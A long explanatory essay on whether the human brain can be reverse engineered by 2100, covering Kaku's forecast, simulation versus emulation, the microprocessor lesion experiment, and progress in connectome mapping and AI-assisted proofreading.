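# Reverse engineering the human brain by 2100 and what it would mean for humanlike robots

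## The prediction and the terms it uses

Reverse engineering the brain means studying an existing brain to work out how its parts produce its functions, well enough to rebuild those functions. Engineers do the same with a rival's engine when they don't have the plans. They take it apart, trace how the pieces connect, watch it run, and check their account by building something that works the same way. A brain never had plans, and it has far more parts than an engine. A human brain contains tens of billions of neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and each neuron influences thousands of others through junctions called synapses.

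Michio Kaku, an American theoretical physicist and popular science writer, gave a timeline for reverse engineering the brain in *Physics of the Future* (Doubleday, 2011), a book about life in the year 2100. He wrote that if scientists fully decoded the human brain by the end of the century, that would be a "giant step" towards humanlike robots. Decoding the brain here means understanding its parts and how they work together, not reading a person's thoughts from a scan. A humanlike robot has a roughly human form and a human level of general competence, while "humanoid" refers only to the form.

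### What Kaku predicted

Kaku's forecast has two stages. He expects computers powerful enough to simulate a human brain, along with crude maps of its wiring, by about the middle of the century. He does not expect full understanding of the brain, or a machine that duplicates its functions, until late in the century. His remark about robots describes what would follow if the decoding succeeded.

Understanding a brain and duplicating one are different achievements, though Kaku mentions them together. A team might copy a brain in enough detail for the copy to work, even if nobody could explain why it did. Another team might understand the principles but lack the hardware to build anything with them. The unexplained copy could be more valuable to a robot maker, but making it would not count as decoding the brain.

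The conditional needs to be judged separately, because it could be true even if nobody decodes a brain by 2100. It could also lose most of its interest if engineers built humanlike robots another way first. The claim is fairly modest. Kaku predicts a giant step towards humanlike robots, which is less than achieving them, and he leaves open whether building one requires decoding a brain at all.

Kaku's dates do not quite fit together. He says reverse engineering the brain is possible by midcentury, but expects that understanding it will take many decades more. The two statements conflict if reverse engineering includes finding out how the brain works, as engineers ordinarily use the term. Kaku most likely uses it loosely, to mean that by midcentury the brain's parts will be located, its wiring will be roughly mapped, and a computer large enough to run a model will exist, even though no one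 will yet know how the brain works. The end of the century is therefore the fairer deadline for the prediction as a whole, and the midcentury items are an early check on whether it is on course.

Kaku names two ways to reverse engineer the brain. One is to simulate neurons on a very large computer, connected as they are in a brain. The other is to cut a brain into slices, find every neuron and map the connections between them. The two methods complement each other. A simulation needs a wiring diagram, which slicing could provide. A sliced brain is dead, so its wiring gives little direct evidence of how the neurons behaved when they were active, which a simulation could model.

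Emulating a brain means reproducing its inner causes in a computer, whereas a simulation need only match its outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides emulation into three capabilities: mapping the brain's structure, building and running the model, and recording the activity of a living brain. Kaku's two routes, even together, leave out recording. Recording supplies the firing rates, timing and synaptic properties that a wiring diagram cannot show, and it gives researchers data to test the finished model against.

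Kaku based his forecasts on interviews with more than 300 scientists and other thinkers, whom he asked to reason from technologies that already existed at least as prototypes. Neil Gershenfeld of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewing *Physics of the Future* for the magazine Physics Today, called the result "a kind of future by committee", with gaps that depended on whom Kaku had happened to interview (Gershenfeld, 2011). He also objected that the book repeated enthusiasts' descriptions of their own projects without checking the physics. For example, Kaku described a contact lens that displays the internet without discussing how an eye could focus on something so close to it. Gershenfeld's review does not discuss the brain, but the same weakness probably affects Kaku's dates, because the people best placed to describe brain simulation or brain slicing are those who do it for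 a living. The dates are best read as a summary of what practitioners hoped for around 2010.

Seven years later, Kaku's date for the robots had not changed much. In remarks that appear in the World Economic Forum's *Physicist Michio Kaku has some powerful predictions for the future* (2018), he predicts that over the decades robots will become as smart as a mouse, then a rat, a cat, a dog and a monkey. He expects them to reach the monkey stage towards 2100, and thinks they could then be a danger to people and might even replace them. He does not mention decoding a brain in that forecast.

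### The 2008 grand challenge

The goal already had official standing in the United States when Kaku wrote. On 15 February 2008 the US National Academy of Engineering announced 14 grand challenges for the century, including "reverse-engineer the brain", cheap solar power, fusion energy, clean water and the prevention of nuclear terror. *NAE Grand Challenges for Engineering*, the project's web page, records that the National Science Foundation requested the project and that William Perry, a former US Secretary of Defense, chaired the committee. Its 18 members included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the Google co-founder Larry Page and the geneticist Craig Venter. None is listed with a post in neuroscience, although more than 50 subject experts reviewed the conclusions.

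The committee declined to rank the challenges or to endorse particular ways of meeting them. However, *The Central Role of Neuroinformatics* (Roysam, Shain and Ascoli, 2009), an editorial on the computing side of brain research, called reverse engineering the brain the Academy's "grandest challenge".

The National Academy of Engineering gave two reasons to reverse engineer the brain, medicine and machine intelligence, but its confidence about the second varied. The introduction to the booklet edition of *NAE Grand Challenges for Engineering* (2017) lists treatments for disease and "clues for new approaches to computerized artificial intelligence" as benefits. The full description of the challenge, which Modha reproduced in *Reverse-engineer the brain* (2008) days after the launch, is much bolder and raises the prospect of reproducing intelligence the way assembly lines turn out cars. It argues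 that general-purpose AI had, as of 2008, stayed out of reach because researchers had designed artificial brains without paying much attention to real ones, much as aircraft designers had worked without learning much from birds. That comparison is awkward for the Academy's case because the aircraft designers succeeded.

The medical reasoning is more concrete. Damage to the hippocampus can disrupt the signals that form and recall memories. Engineers who knew the healthy signalling pattern could in principle build a chip that records signals from intact tissue and generates new ones to bypass the damage. Simulated brains might also let researchers test drugs and implants. Some of these benefits could come from decoding only part of the brain, so researchers could make progress on the Academy's challenge before reaching Kaku's end point. The Academy set no deadline for the brain challenge and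 no test for whether it has been met.

*Reverse Engineering the Brain* (2008), a blog post from the week of the announcement, separates the brain's "hardware", meaning how neurons and other cells physically produce memory and perception, from its "software", meaning the information a brain holds and how its regions combine to produce mood, thought and behaviour. It predicts that the software will be the harder half. Kaku's two dates roughly follow this division, with machinery and maps first and understanding decades later. But the division is less clear in a brain than in a computer. The post notes that the strength of connections between neurons relates to memory, so some of the software is a physical feature of the hardware, and a map too crude to show connection strengths would leave it out.

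### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron receives signals from thousands of other neurons at its synapses. Some signals push it towards firing and others hold it back. When the combined push is strong enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre. At the end of the fibre, the pulse releases molecules called neurotransmitters, which cross to the next neuron and excite or inhibit it.

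Spikes carry information in several ways at once. In the Academy's account, which Modha reproduced, a neuron's firing rate depends on the sum of the messages it receives, some neurons fire in rapid bursts and others more slowly, and much of mental life seems to depend on neurons in different parts of the brain firing in synchrony. To predict what one neuron will do, a researcher therefore needs to know which neurons send it messages, whether each one excites or inhibits it, how strongly, and when.

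Real nervous systems also depart from this textbook scheme. In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is widely used in research, Zanichelli and colleagues report that only a few neurons are thought to spike. Its motor neurons appear to use graded signals, which rise and fall smoothly. Some of the worm's neurons also connect through gap junctions, channels that carry signals directly between cells without neurotransmitters.

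A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain that they judged complete enough to be called a connectome. From it they also derived a much coarser map, a "projectome", which shows only how 78 regions of the fly's brain project to one another. Kaku's crude maps of the human brain could fall anywhere between these two levels of detail. A projectome of the human brain would take far less work than a connectome, but it would also be far less useful for rebuilding the brain's function.

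### How big the brains are

Researchers in this field often refer to four animals, and the differences between those animals' nervous systems account for much of the disagreement over dates. The worm has about 300 neurons in its whole body. The classic 1986 map of its nervous system contains roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions. Dorkenwald and colleagues put the worm at about 10,000 synapses, to the nearest power of ten. Their fruit fly map contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them.

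Zanichelli and colleagues' computing budget for the mouse brain allows 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron and one to two terabytes in total, which implies about 67 million neurons. The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* places 16 billion of those in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, so a project that decoded only the cortex would cover less than a fifth of the neurons. The review also counts 84 billion other cells, most of them glia, which surround and support the neurons.

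| Animal | Neurons | Times the animal above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Fruit fly (brain) | 139,255 | about 460 | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Mouse (brain) | about 70 million | about 500 | worked out from Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Human (brain) | about 86 billion | about 1,200 | *The uniqueness of the human brain* |

From worm to fly to human, the number of synapses grows faster than the number of neurons. The worm has around 17 chemical synapses per neuron and the fly about 390. According to the Academy's description, a typical nerve cell has tens of thousands of connections. Even at ten thousand each, 86 billion neurons would have about 860 trillion connections, though this estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude. Scaling up from the fly by neuron count alone, a factor of about 600,000, will therefore underestimate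 the number of connections.

The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than its popularity suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a 2009 study of four men's brains, which averaged 86.1 billion neurons with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Because the sample was so small, Goriely calculated a wide 95% confidence interval for the average among such men, from 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same counting method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, with a confidence interval from 61 to 73 billion. The women were older and their brains lighter, but Goriely could not show that either fact explains the difference, and errors in the laboratory procedure are also possible.

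Kaku used the older figure of 100 billion neurons, which was standard until 2009 and is still common. Goriely found no study behind it, though it became the accepted figure in the literature around 1991. The error hardly matters for judging the prediction, because the whole range from 61 to 99 billion spans a factor of 1.6, while a human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain.

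## What would count as a decoded brain

Kaku's prediction has a date but no test, and at least four different achievements could pass for success. In rough order of difficulty they are:

1. A complete map of the brain's wiring, or connectome.
2. A simulation that matches the brain's behaviour, whatever happens inside the model.
3. An emulation, which produces the behaviour through the same inner causes as the brain.
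4. An explanation of how the brain works that people can use to design something new.

Scientists can reach one of these milestones many years before the next. Biologists published the roundworm's wiring in 1986. Four decades later, Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains, said in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists still had not managed to emulate the worm's brain activity. A 1985 prediction that biologists would decode the worm's nervous system within a year would have been correct if "decode" meant mapping the wiring, but at least 40 years too early if it meant emulating the activity.

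A forecast that the human brain will be decoded is hard to judge until the forecaster defines "decoded." Kaku's forecast for the end of the century covers both an explanation and an emulation, since it includes full understanding of the brain and a machine that duplicates its functions.

### Simulation and emulation

The distinction between simulating and emulating a brain comes from computer science, by way of Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They describe a system with a state x(t), which changes from one moment to the next under a rule f that also takes account of inputs I. A second rule, g, turns the state into outputs O:

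x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state and its own rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's f, apart from a relabelling of the states, which simulation does not require.

A strict version of this definition is probably too hard for any model of a brain to meet. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference in the starting state grows until the model and the original no longer match. They suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own random noise. The model would then do something the brain might have done, though perhaps not what it did. A fair test would compare patterns of activity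 and responses rather than individual spikes and their exact timing.

A language model, a program that learns to predict the next words of a text, illustrates the difference between imitating a person and understanding their brain. Maximilian Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025) that such a model will excel at imitating a person if it trains on enough of that person's writing, speech or behaviour. If it trained on a long diary, for instance, it could write convincing new entries. It would simulate one slice of the diarist's behaviour, but a neuroscientist who looked inside it would learn very little about the diarist's brain.

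By this definition, people have already built partial simulations of the human brain. Schons calls large language models "widely successful brain simulation models", though in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* he more cautiously credits them with replicating certain aspects of human behaviour. Developers did not need a map of any brain to build these models, so the order of difficulty is not strict.

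The strength of a claim to have simulated a brain therefore depends on the range of behaviour the simulation reproduces. Zanichelli and colleagues grade a model by how complex its outputs are, how much of an individual's personality they reproduce, whether they hold up in unfamiliar situations, and whether the model learns over seconds, days or years. The diary program might do well on personality, but it would learn nothing lasting from later experience unless its developers retrained it.

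### The minimum for an emulation

Emulation has a floor. On *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the report, Zanichelli and colleagues list what a "minimal brain emulation" must do:

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons
- follow an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses
- include the brain's different types of cell
- represent each neuron as at least a "point neuron", which adds up its inputs and fires but has no shape
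- run on the timescale of spikes.

This list omits plasticity and neuromodulation, so a model could qualify without being able to learn anything. It could also qualify without being accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the baseline as necessary but not sufficient, and treat faithfulness, or how well the model's predictions match the living animal, as a separate measurement.

Schons's own working definition is stricter. It requires neurons divided into several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, non-neural cells, and a virtual body. No official definition exists, and neuroscientists disagree about how much of this detail is necessary.

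The term "whole brain" also needs a numerical threshold. In their report, Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain, while their website requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The difference could matter a good deal for a human brain, because 10% of its 86 billion neurons is 8.6 billion, and the cerebral cortex has only about 16 billion. A model could therefore leave out half the cortex and still meet the 90% threshold. The volume condition would probably exclude such a model, because the cortex makes up a much larger share of the brain's volume than of its neurons.

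Counting neurons may be the wrong way to judge a model of the brain. The "measurement-defined emulation scale" in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain?* judges a model's achievable fidelity by the resolution and completeness of the biological measurements behind it, and by whether researchers can update them. A model with 86 billion neurons that weren't based on such measurements would score low on that scale.

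### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom explain how a copy of a brain could work even if nobody understood it. Building an emulation, they argue, takes a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Whatever the parts do together should then appear in the model without anyone programming it in. For example, if synchronised rhythms turn out to bind separate features into a single concept, an accurate enough model of the neurons would generate those rhythms even if its builders had never heard of them.

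Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some understanding is necessary, since the builders must know which data matter and be able to recognise a model that works. But their scale of success criteria gives understanding little weight, and a team could in principle meet every criterion without being able to explain how intelligence arises from neurons. The lowest levels are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines the two, none of which they count as an emulation. The next levels are a model that produces basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness, then one with the full behaviour and learning capacity of the species, and then one that resembles a particular individual's brain more than anyone else's. The top levels concern filling a social role such as a job, having conscious experience, and being the same person as the original.

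Researchers can copy a language model exactly without being able to fully explain how it works. They can also record every operation inside it and alter any part. Yet *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the study of these models' inner workings as "pre-paradigmatic", with a growing number of intriguing results but little consensus on a framework for interpreting them.

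### Marr's three levels

The British neuroscientist David Marr, working with Tomaso Poggio, proposed that a full explanation of a system should cover the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

An adding circuit on a computer chip is a simple example. The problem is to find the sum of two numbers, and the procedure is to add them one column at a time and carry. The physical parts are transistors, tiny electrical switches that engineers group into logic gates. Somebody who knew every transistor and wire could copy the circuit without knowing that it adds.

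Marr doubted that anyone could explain perception by studying neurons alone. In a 1982 remark quoted in Pocket's *How brain scientists forgot that brains have owners*, he compared this to explaining a bird's flight by studying only its feathers.

Lindsay (2022) writes in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that most systems neuroscientists, who study how circuits of neurons process information, want something close to Marr's middle level. They want a simplified series of steps that they can think through and use to predict new results. One of her examples is an account of how people recognise objects from any angle. Different views of a cup at first produce patterns of activity that are tangled with those for other objects, and successive visual areas gradually separate them. The account ignores most of what individual neurons do, but it still leads to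 experiments.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) mentions two practical tests of understanding that engineers might prefer. The first, from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, is whether someone can fix the system when it breaks. The second is whether someone can describe a brain region's inputs, outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough that an artificial part could replace it.

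### The microprocessor experiment

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience could produce this kind of understanding, even with unlimited data. They could not test this on a brain, because nobody knows the right answer in advance, so they applied the methods to the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor. It powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's video game console.

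Another team, Visual6502, had already stripped the chip with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors. The result was in effect the chip's connectome. It was accurate enough that a simulator built from it can run the original games while calculating the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of one animal, and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow to play and had no working controls, so the data cover only the games starting up.

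Their simplest experiment imitated lesion studies, in which neuroscientists look at what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference. Disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, while 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

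Each of those 186 transistors belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that all sorts of programs use, so none is specific to one game. By the usual logic of lesion studies, some of them would still be classed as "Donkey Kong transistors". A different set of games would probably have produced a different list.

The other methods also gave orderly results. The chip holds the numbers it is working on in small stores called registers, and collects the results of its arithmetic in a store called the accumulator.

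| What Jonas and Kording did | What they found | What was wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted transistors into types by their connections | Several types, some with real roles such as holding a value | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | The five examples they displayed had no direct connection with brightness |
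| Looked for coordination among 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | The pattern gave no clue to the simple way transistors interact |
| Averaged the activity in each region | Brain-like rhythms that varied by region | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Tested whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some true influences, such as registers on the accumulator | In Pitfall, the accumulator's influence on the registers did not show up |
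| Reduced the activity of all the transistors to six combined signals | The chip's clock, and its switching between reading and writing memory | Neither finding explains how the chip processes information |

Electrical engineering students learn that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two registers, for example), and fetches the next one. None of the methods led to that short explanation, even though Jonas and Kording had a complete map and a working copy of the chip and could record everything it did.

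They blame the failure on the approach rather than the difficulty of the chip. Experiments that isolated a single computation would have helped, as would better theory, because someone who expects a processor to contain adders can look for them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly argues that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. This seems right, though the experiment applied common methods in ordinary ways to a narrow range of activity, so it cannot rule out that cleverer methods would have succeeded.

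### Is the comparison fair?

Brown (2014) had already imagined a similar experiment in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the display, without understanding how a computer works. Jonas told Science News, for *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), that when he presented the real experiment at a workshop, some people wished they had done it themselves and others accused him of attacking a straw man.

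Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He argued that a chip responds the same way every time, while a brain varies, and that brains have spare circuits that can compensate for damage. Learning changes a brain's wiring, but a chip's programs are separate from its wiring. Evolution shaped the brain over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the 6502 to a specification. He therefore thought nobody should expect methods for one to work on the other.

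These differences are real, but several make the brain harder to analyze than the chip. Spare circuits, for instance, can hide the effect of a lesion. Jonas and Kording also note that the chip has far fewer parts than a brain, and that its parts are all alike and free of randomness. Sejnowski's objection would be stronger if someone showed that the methods depend on a feature that brains have and chips lack.

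Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University had a different complaint, telling Communications of the ACM that one group's failure to work out a chip is little evidence of what a whole field could do over decades while developing specialised tools and theories. He did agree that data are necessary but not sufficient. Astronomers had plenty of data on the planets, and Kepler found laws that described their motion, but it took Newton's concepts of force and gravity to explain it.

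Benster gives the most constructive reply in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, noting that Jonas and Kording disabled transistors but never set the inputs to a small group of them to see what came out. Someone who did that could first learn how one transistor works, then identify the logic gates, then an adder, and with the wiring map could eventually assemble a description that would satisfy an engineer. This approach is plausible for a chip, but Benster admits that it may not carry over to the brain, since nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules in this way.

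Lindsay proposes the artificial neural network as a fairer stand-in for the brain. Its units add up weighted inputs much as neurons do, it learns its task instead of following a design, and researchers can observe and alter all of it. Some results from these networks support Jonas and Kording. Neuroscientists have long assumed that a cell that responds strongly to one thing must be important for processing it. In artificial networks, this selectivity matters much less than they assumed, and strong selectivity can even go with worse performance. So at least one of the methods that gave misleading results on the chip is also unreliable on a system more like a brain.

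### Checking an announcement

Anyone who reads that scientists have decoded a brain can ask:

- Which finishing line have they crossed: a map, a simulation, an emulation or an explanation?
- Whose brain is it, and how much of it does the work cover? A whole-brain model should include at least 90% of the neurons, and preferably 95% of both neurons and volume.
- Did the researchers measure the wiring in a real brain, or fill it in from statistical rules?
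- Does the model learn, and does it include neuromodulation? It can be a minimal brain emulation without either.
- Does it react to disturbance as the animal would? Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* suggests poking a simulated worm or shining a light on it, and checking that it goes on behaving like a worm without its errors building up over time.
- Did the tests use situations that played no part in tuning the model?
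- If the claim is an explanation, did it correctly predict the result of a new experiment?
- Have the same methods ever recovered the workings of a system that people already understood?
- Can an engineer use the explanation to repair part of a brain, replace it, or build something new that works on the same principle?

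## Mapping the brain's wiring

A connectome is the least demanding of the four milestones, and by late 2025 biologists had finished one only for worms and fruit flies. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues mapped the worm using the slicing method that Kaku described. They photographed each slice through a microscope and followed every neuron by hand from one picture to the next. The work took 16 years, as Januszewski and Rieger (2026) of Google Research note in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*.

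Neurons are hard to follow because they are long and thin. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide, and the thinnest axons, the output fibres that carry a neuron's spikes, are about 50 nanometres wide. An axon that starts in the brain can end in the lower spine. Tracing one requires images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 to 20 nanometres across. If each image covers a depth of 20 nanometres, one millimetre of axon runs through 50,000 images. Software that lost the axon once in every 100,000 images on average would still fail on about 40% of one-millimetre stretches.

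### From a brain to a wiring diagram

As the animal dies, researchers pump chemicals through its brain to preserve the structure. They remove the brain, cut it into slabs about a millimetre thick if it is too big to handle whole, and stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes visible to an electron microscope. Some teams then use a knife to cut sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and photograph them one by one. Others photograph the surface of the block, strip off 5 to 20 nanometres with an ion beam, and repeat. The ion beam gives finer detail in depth, but the knife is generally faster over large areas.

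Software lines up the images and stacks them into a volume. A neural network then works out which voxels belong to the same cell, a step called segmentation. Damage to the tissue makes both steps harder. *ConnectomeBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can correct the results, lists missing slices, damaged slices and uneven staining among the causes of error. To fix errors, human proofreaders rotate the reconstructed neurons on a screen, compare them with the original images, and join or separate pieces.

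Some teams also label particular molecules, such as the receptors at a synapse. They stain the tissue with antibodies that carry fluorescent dyes, photograph it, wash it and repeat with different antibodies. The method works much better with light microscopes than with electron microscopes, which produce only grey images.

### Electron, expansion and X-ray microscopy

Nearly all existing synapse-level maps come from electron microscopes. The fastest machines split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan in parallel. They can reach a peak of 3.6 billion voxels a second, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the effective rate at 100 to 200 million after accounting for downtime and sample changes.

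Expansion microscopy reveals fine detail by enlarging the tissue. *Nanoscale Imaging of Biological Tissues*, a review of the techniques, describes how researchers anchor the molecules of interest to a gel, dissolve the rigid structures that would resist stretching, and add water. The gel swells to four or five times its original size in every direction, which improves the resolution of an ordinary light microscope from about 300 nanometres to 70. A newer version called LICONN expands the tissue 16 times and resolves about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. That is enough to trace every neuron in a small block of mouse cortex, and the same images can show several labelled proteins.

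The drawback is the amount of material to photograph. As *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) notes, resolution improves in proportion to the expansion, but volume grows with the cube of the expansion. A mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre, expanded 16 times in each dimension, would become about two litres of gel. LICONN's developers needed 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, so one of their microscopes would take around 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with about 80 years for a 91-beam electron microscope.

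Faster light microscopes could reverse that comparison. One, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels a second, compared with LICONN's 17 million, and costs at most about $250,000. If it could image tissue prepared for LICONN at the same resolution, the 370 years would fall to about seven. But so far its developers have used it only at much coarser resolution, to trace a sparse set of labelled neurons across the brain.

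X-rays pass through tissue several millimetres thick, so researchers can avoid most of the slicing. They have resolved single synapses this way, but only in small, specially prepared samples. For large volumes they need a synchrotron, which is a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Time on these machines is scarce.

The international collaboration SYNAPSE plans to use synchrotrons to map a whole human brain at 300 nanometres. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, and at that rate a human brain would take about 2.3 years of continuous imaging. A 300-nanometre voxel is six times as wide as the thinnest axons, so the map would show the positions of cells and the routes of the main fibre bundles, but not the synapses. Such a map would fit Kaku's description of a crude map by midcentury, and it could easily arrive before then.

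Expanding the tissue before X-raying it might combine speed with detail. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* achieved enough contrast to show cell bodies in expanded tissue, but the stain also stuck to too much else for the fibres between the cells to be visible.

The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| | Electron | Expansion | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest detail | Below 10 nm | About 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth | Below 40 nm in small samples, 300 nm planned for a human brain |
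| Speed | 100–200 million voxels a second | 17 million voxels a second (LICONN) | 1 cubic millimetre a minute at 300 nm |
| Equipment | $0.5–10 million per machine, and about as much again for upkeep over 3–5 years | A standard light microscope | A synchrotron |
| Molecular information | Very little | More than 20 proteins in one sample | Little so far |

### What scientists have mapped

The female fly map that Dorkenwald and colleagues published in 2024 covers only the brain. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* presents the first finished connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,000 neurons, including those in the optic lobes and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Because the brain and cord come from one animal, researchers can follow a pathway from the eyes to the circuits that control the body, rather than only the part inside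 the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues listed this reconstruction in September 2025, and Januszewski and Jain (2026) introduced it to a wider public in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*.

No one has mapped a mammal's brain on this scale. The best-known piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes how the MICrONS Consortium recorded around 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then imaged the same tissue with electron microscopes. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells, of which roughly 120,000 are neurons, and half a billion synapses. By January 2025 proofreaders had checked about 1,700 of the axons, less than 2%, while software estimated the rest of the wiring.

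The human counterpart is a thin slab of temporal cortex that surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy. A team from Harvard and Google published a reconstruction of it in 2024, containing about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses. The first release included only 104 proofread cells, and expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron.

Zanichelli and colleagues give two figures for the slab's share of a human brain, 0.00007% and 0.000001%. The slab measures 1.05 cubic millimetres and a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the share is about 0.00009%, or one part in 1.1 million. The 0.00007% figure is about right for a brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres, but 0.000001% is too low by a factor of almost 90.

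In Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*, Viren Jain, who leads Google's brain-mapping team, said that some axons in this tiny sample had unexpectedly tangled around themselves in knots. Nobody knows what the knots do, if anything.

### Split and merge errors

Tracing software makes two main kinds of mistake. A split error breaks one neuron into several pieces, so synapses on a detached piece are not attributed to the right cell. A merge error joins two neurons, which adds false connections to the map.

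Some errors are easy to spot. A traced neuron with two cell bodies must be a merge, and a piece of axon that stops in the middle of the tissue, with no cell body at either end, is probably a split. Others show up only as an unlikely shape, such as a branch that turns too sharply. The most troublesome errors look normal, and a proofreader has to go back to the original images to find them.

Fly neurons take much less time to proofread than mouse neurons, which are far larger and have more branches. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) gives 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced work, 40 hours costs $400. The 40 hours cover only the nearby branches of one of the hardest types of cell to trace, so the average neuron should cost less.

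A finished connectome still has gaps. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the corrections that proofreaders had made to the male fly map. The model then attached another 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a proofreader four years. This raised the share of connections the map accounts for by only 1.3 percentage points. The same approach could have delivered 90% of the value of one stage of proofreading at a fifth of the cost.

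### AI tracing and protein barcodes

PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, automates part of a proofreader's judgement. It identifies short segments of neurons and proposes many ways to join them. A second neural network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, then scores how realistic each assembled shape looks. On high-quality images of mouse cortex, this let proofreaders cover up to 84 times as much tissue in the same time, compared with earlier estimates.

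People still have a great deal of proofreading to do, however. Schons reports that a person using PATHFINDER can proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 years for one full-time worker. Januszewski and Rieger's numbers imply almost the same total. They trained PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes, which cut its errors by 4.4%, and they calculate that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If proofreading time falls in proportion to errors, the whole job is about 3,600 person-years.

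Further improvement seems likely, because each correction by a proofreader can help train the next model. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 716,000 proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly data. But results from clean images of one brain region may not carry over to a whole brain, where some sections will have folds, tears or poor staining.

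E11 Bio, a nonprofit, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its PRISM method uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins, and each neuron makes its own combination, which serves as a barcode. Researchers then expand the tissue fivefold and stain it repeatedly to read the codes. If an axon disappears into a damaged section, software can look for the same code on the other side. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a pilot study in mouse hippocampus. The barcodes made automatic tracing of the labelled neurons eight times as accurate as with a single colour, and allowed software to reconnect pieces hundreds of micrometres apart. The test covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre.

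Eighteen proteins, each either present or absent, allow about 262,000 combinations, so in a mouse brain an average of 270 neurons would share each one. Position usually distinguishes two neurons with the same combination. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 proteins, about 10 million of the human brain's neurons, or roughly one in 8,000, would share a combination with a neuron they connect to.

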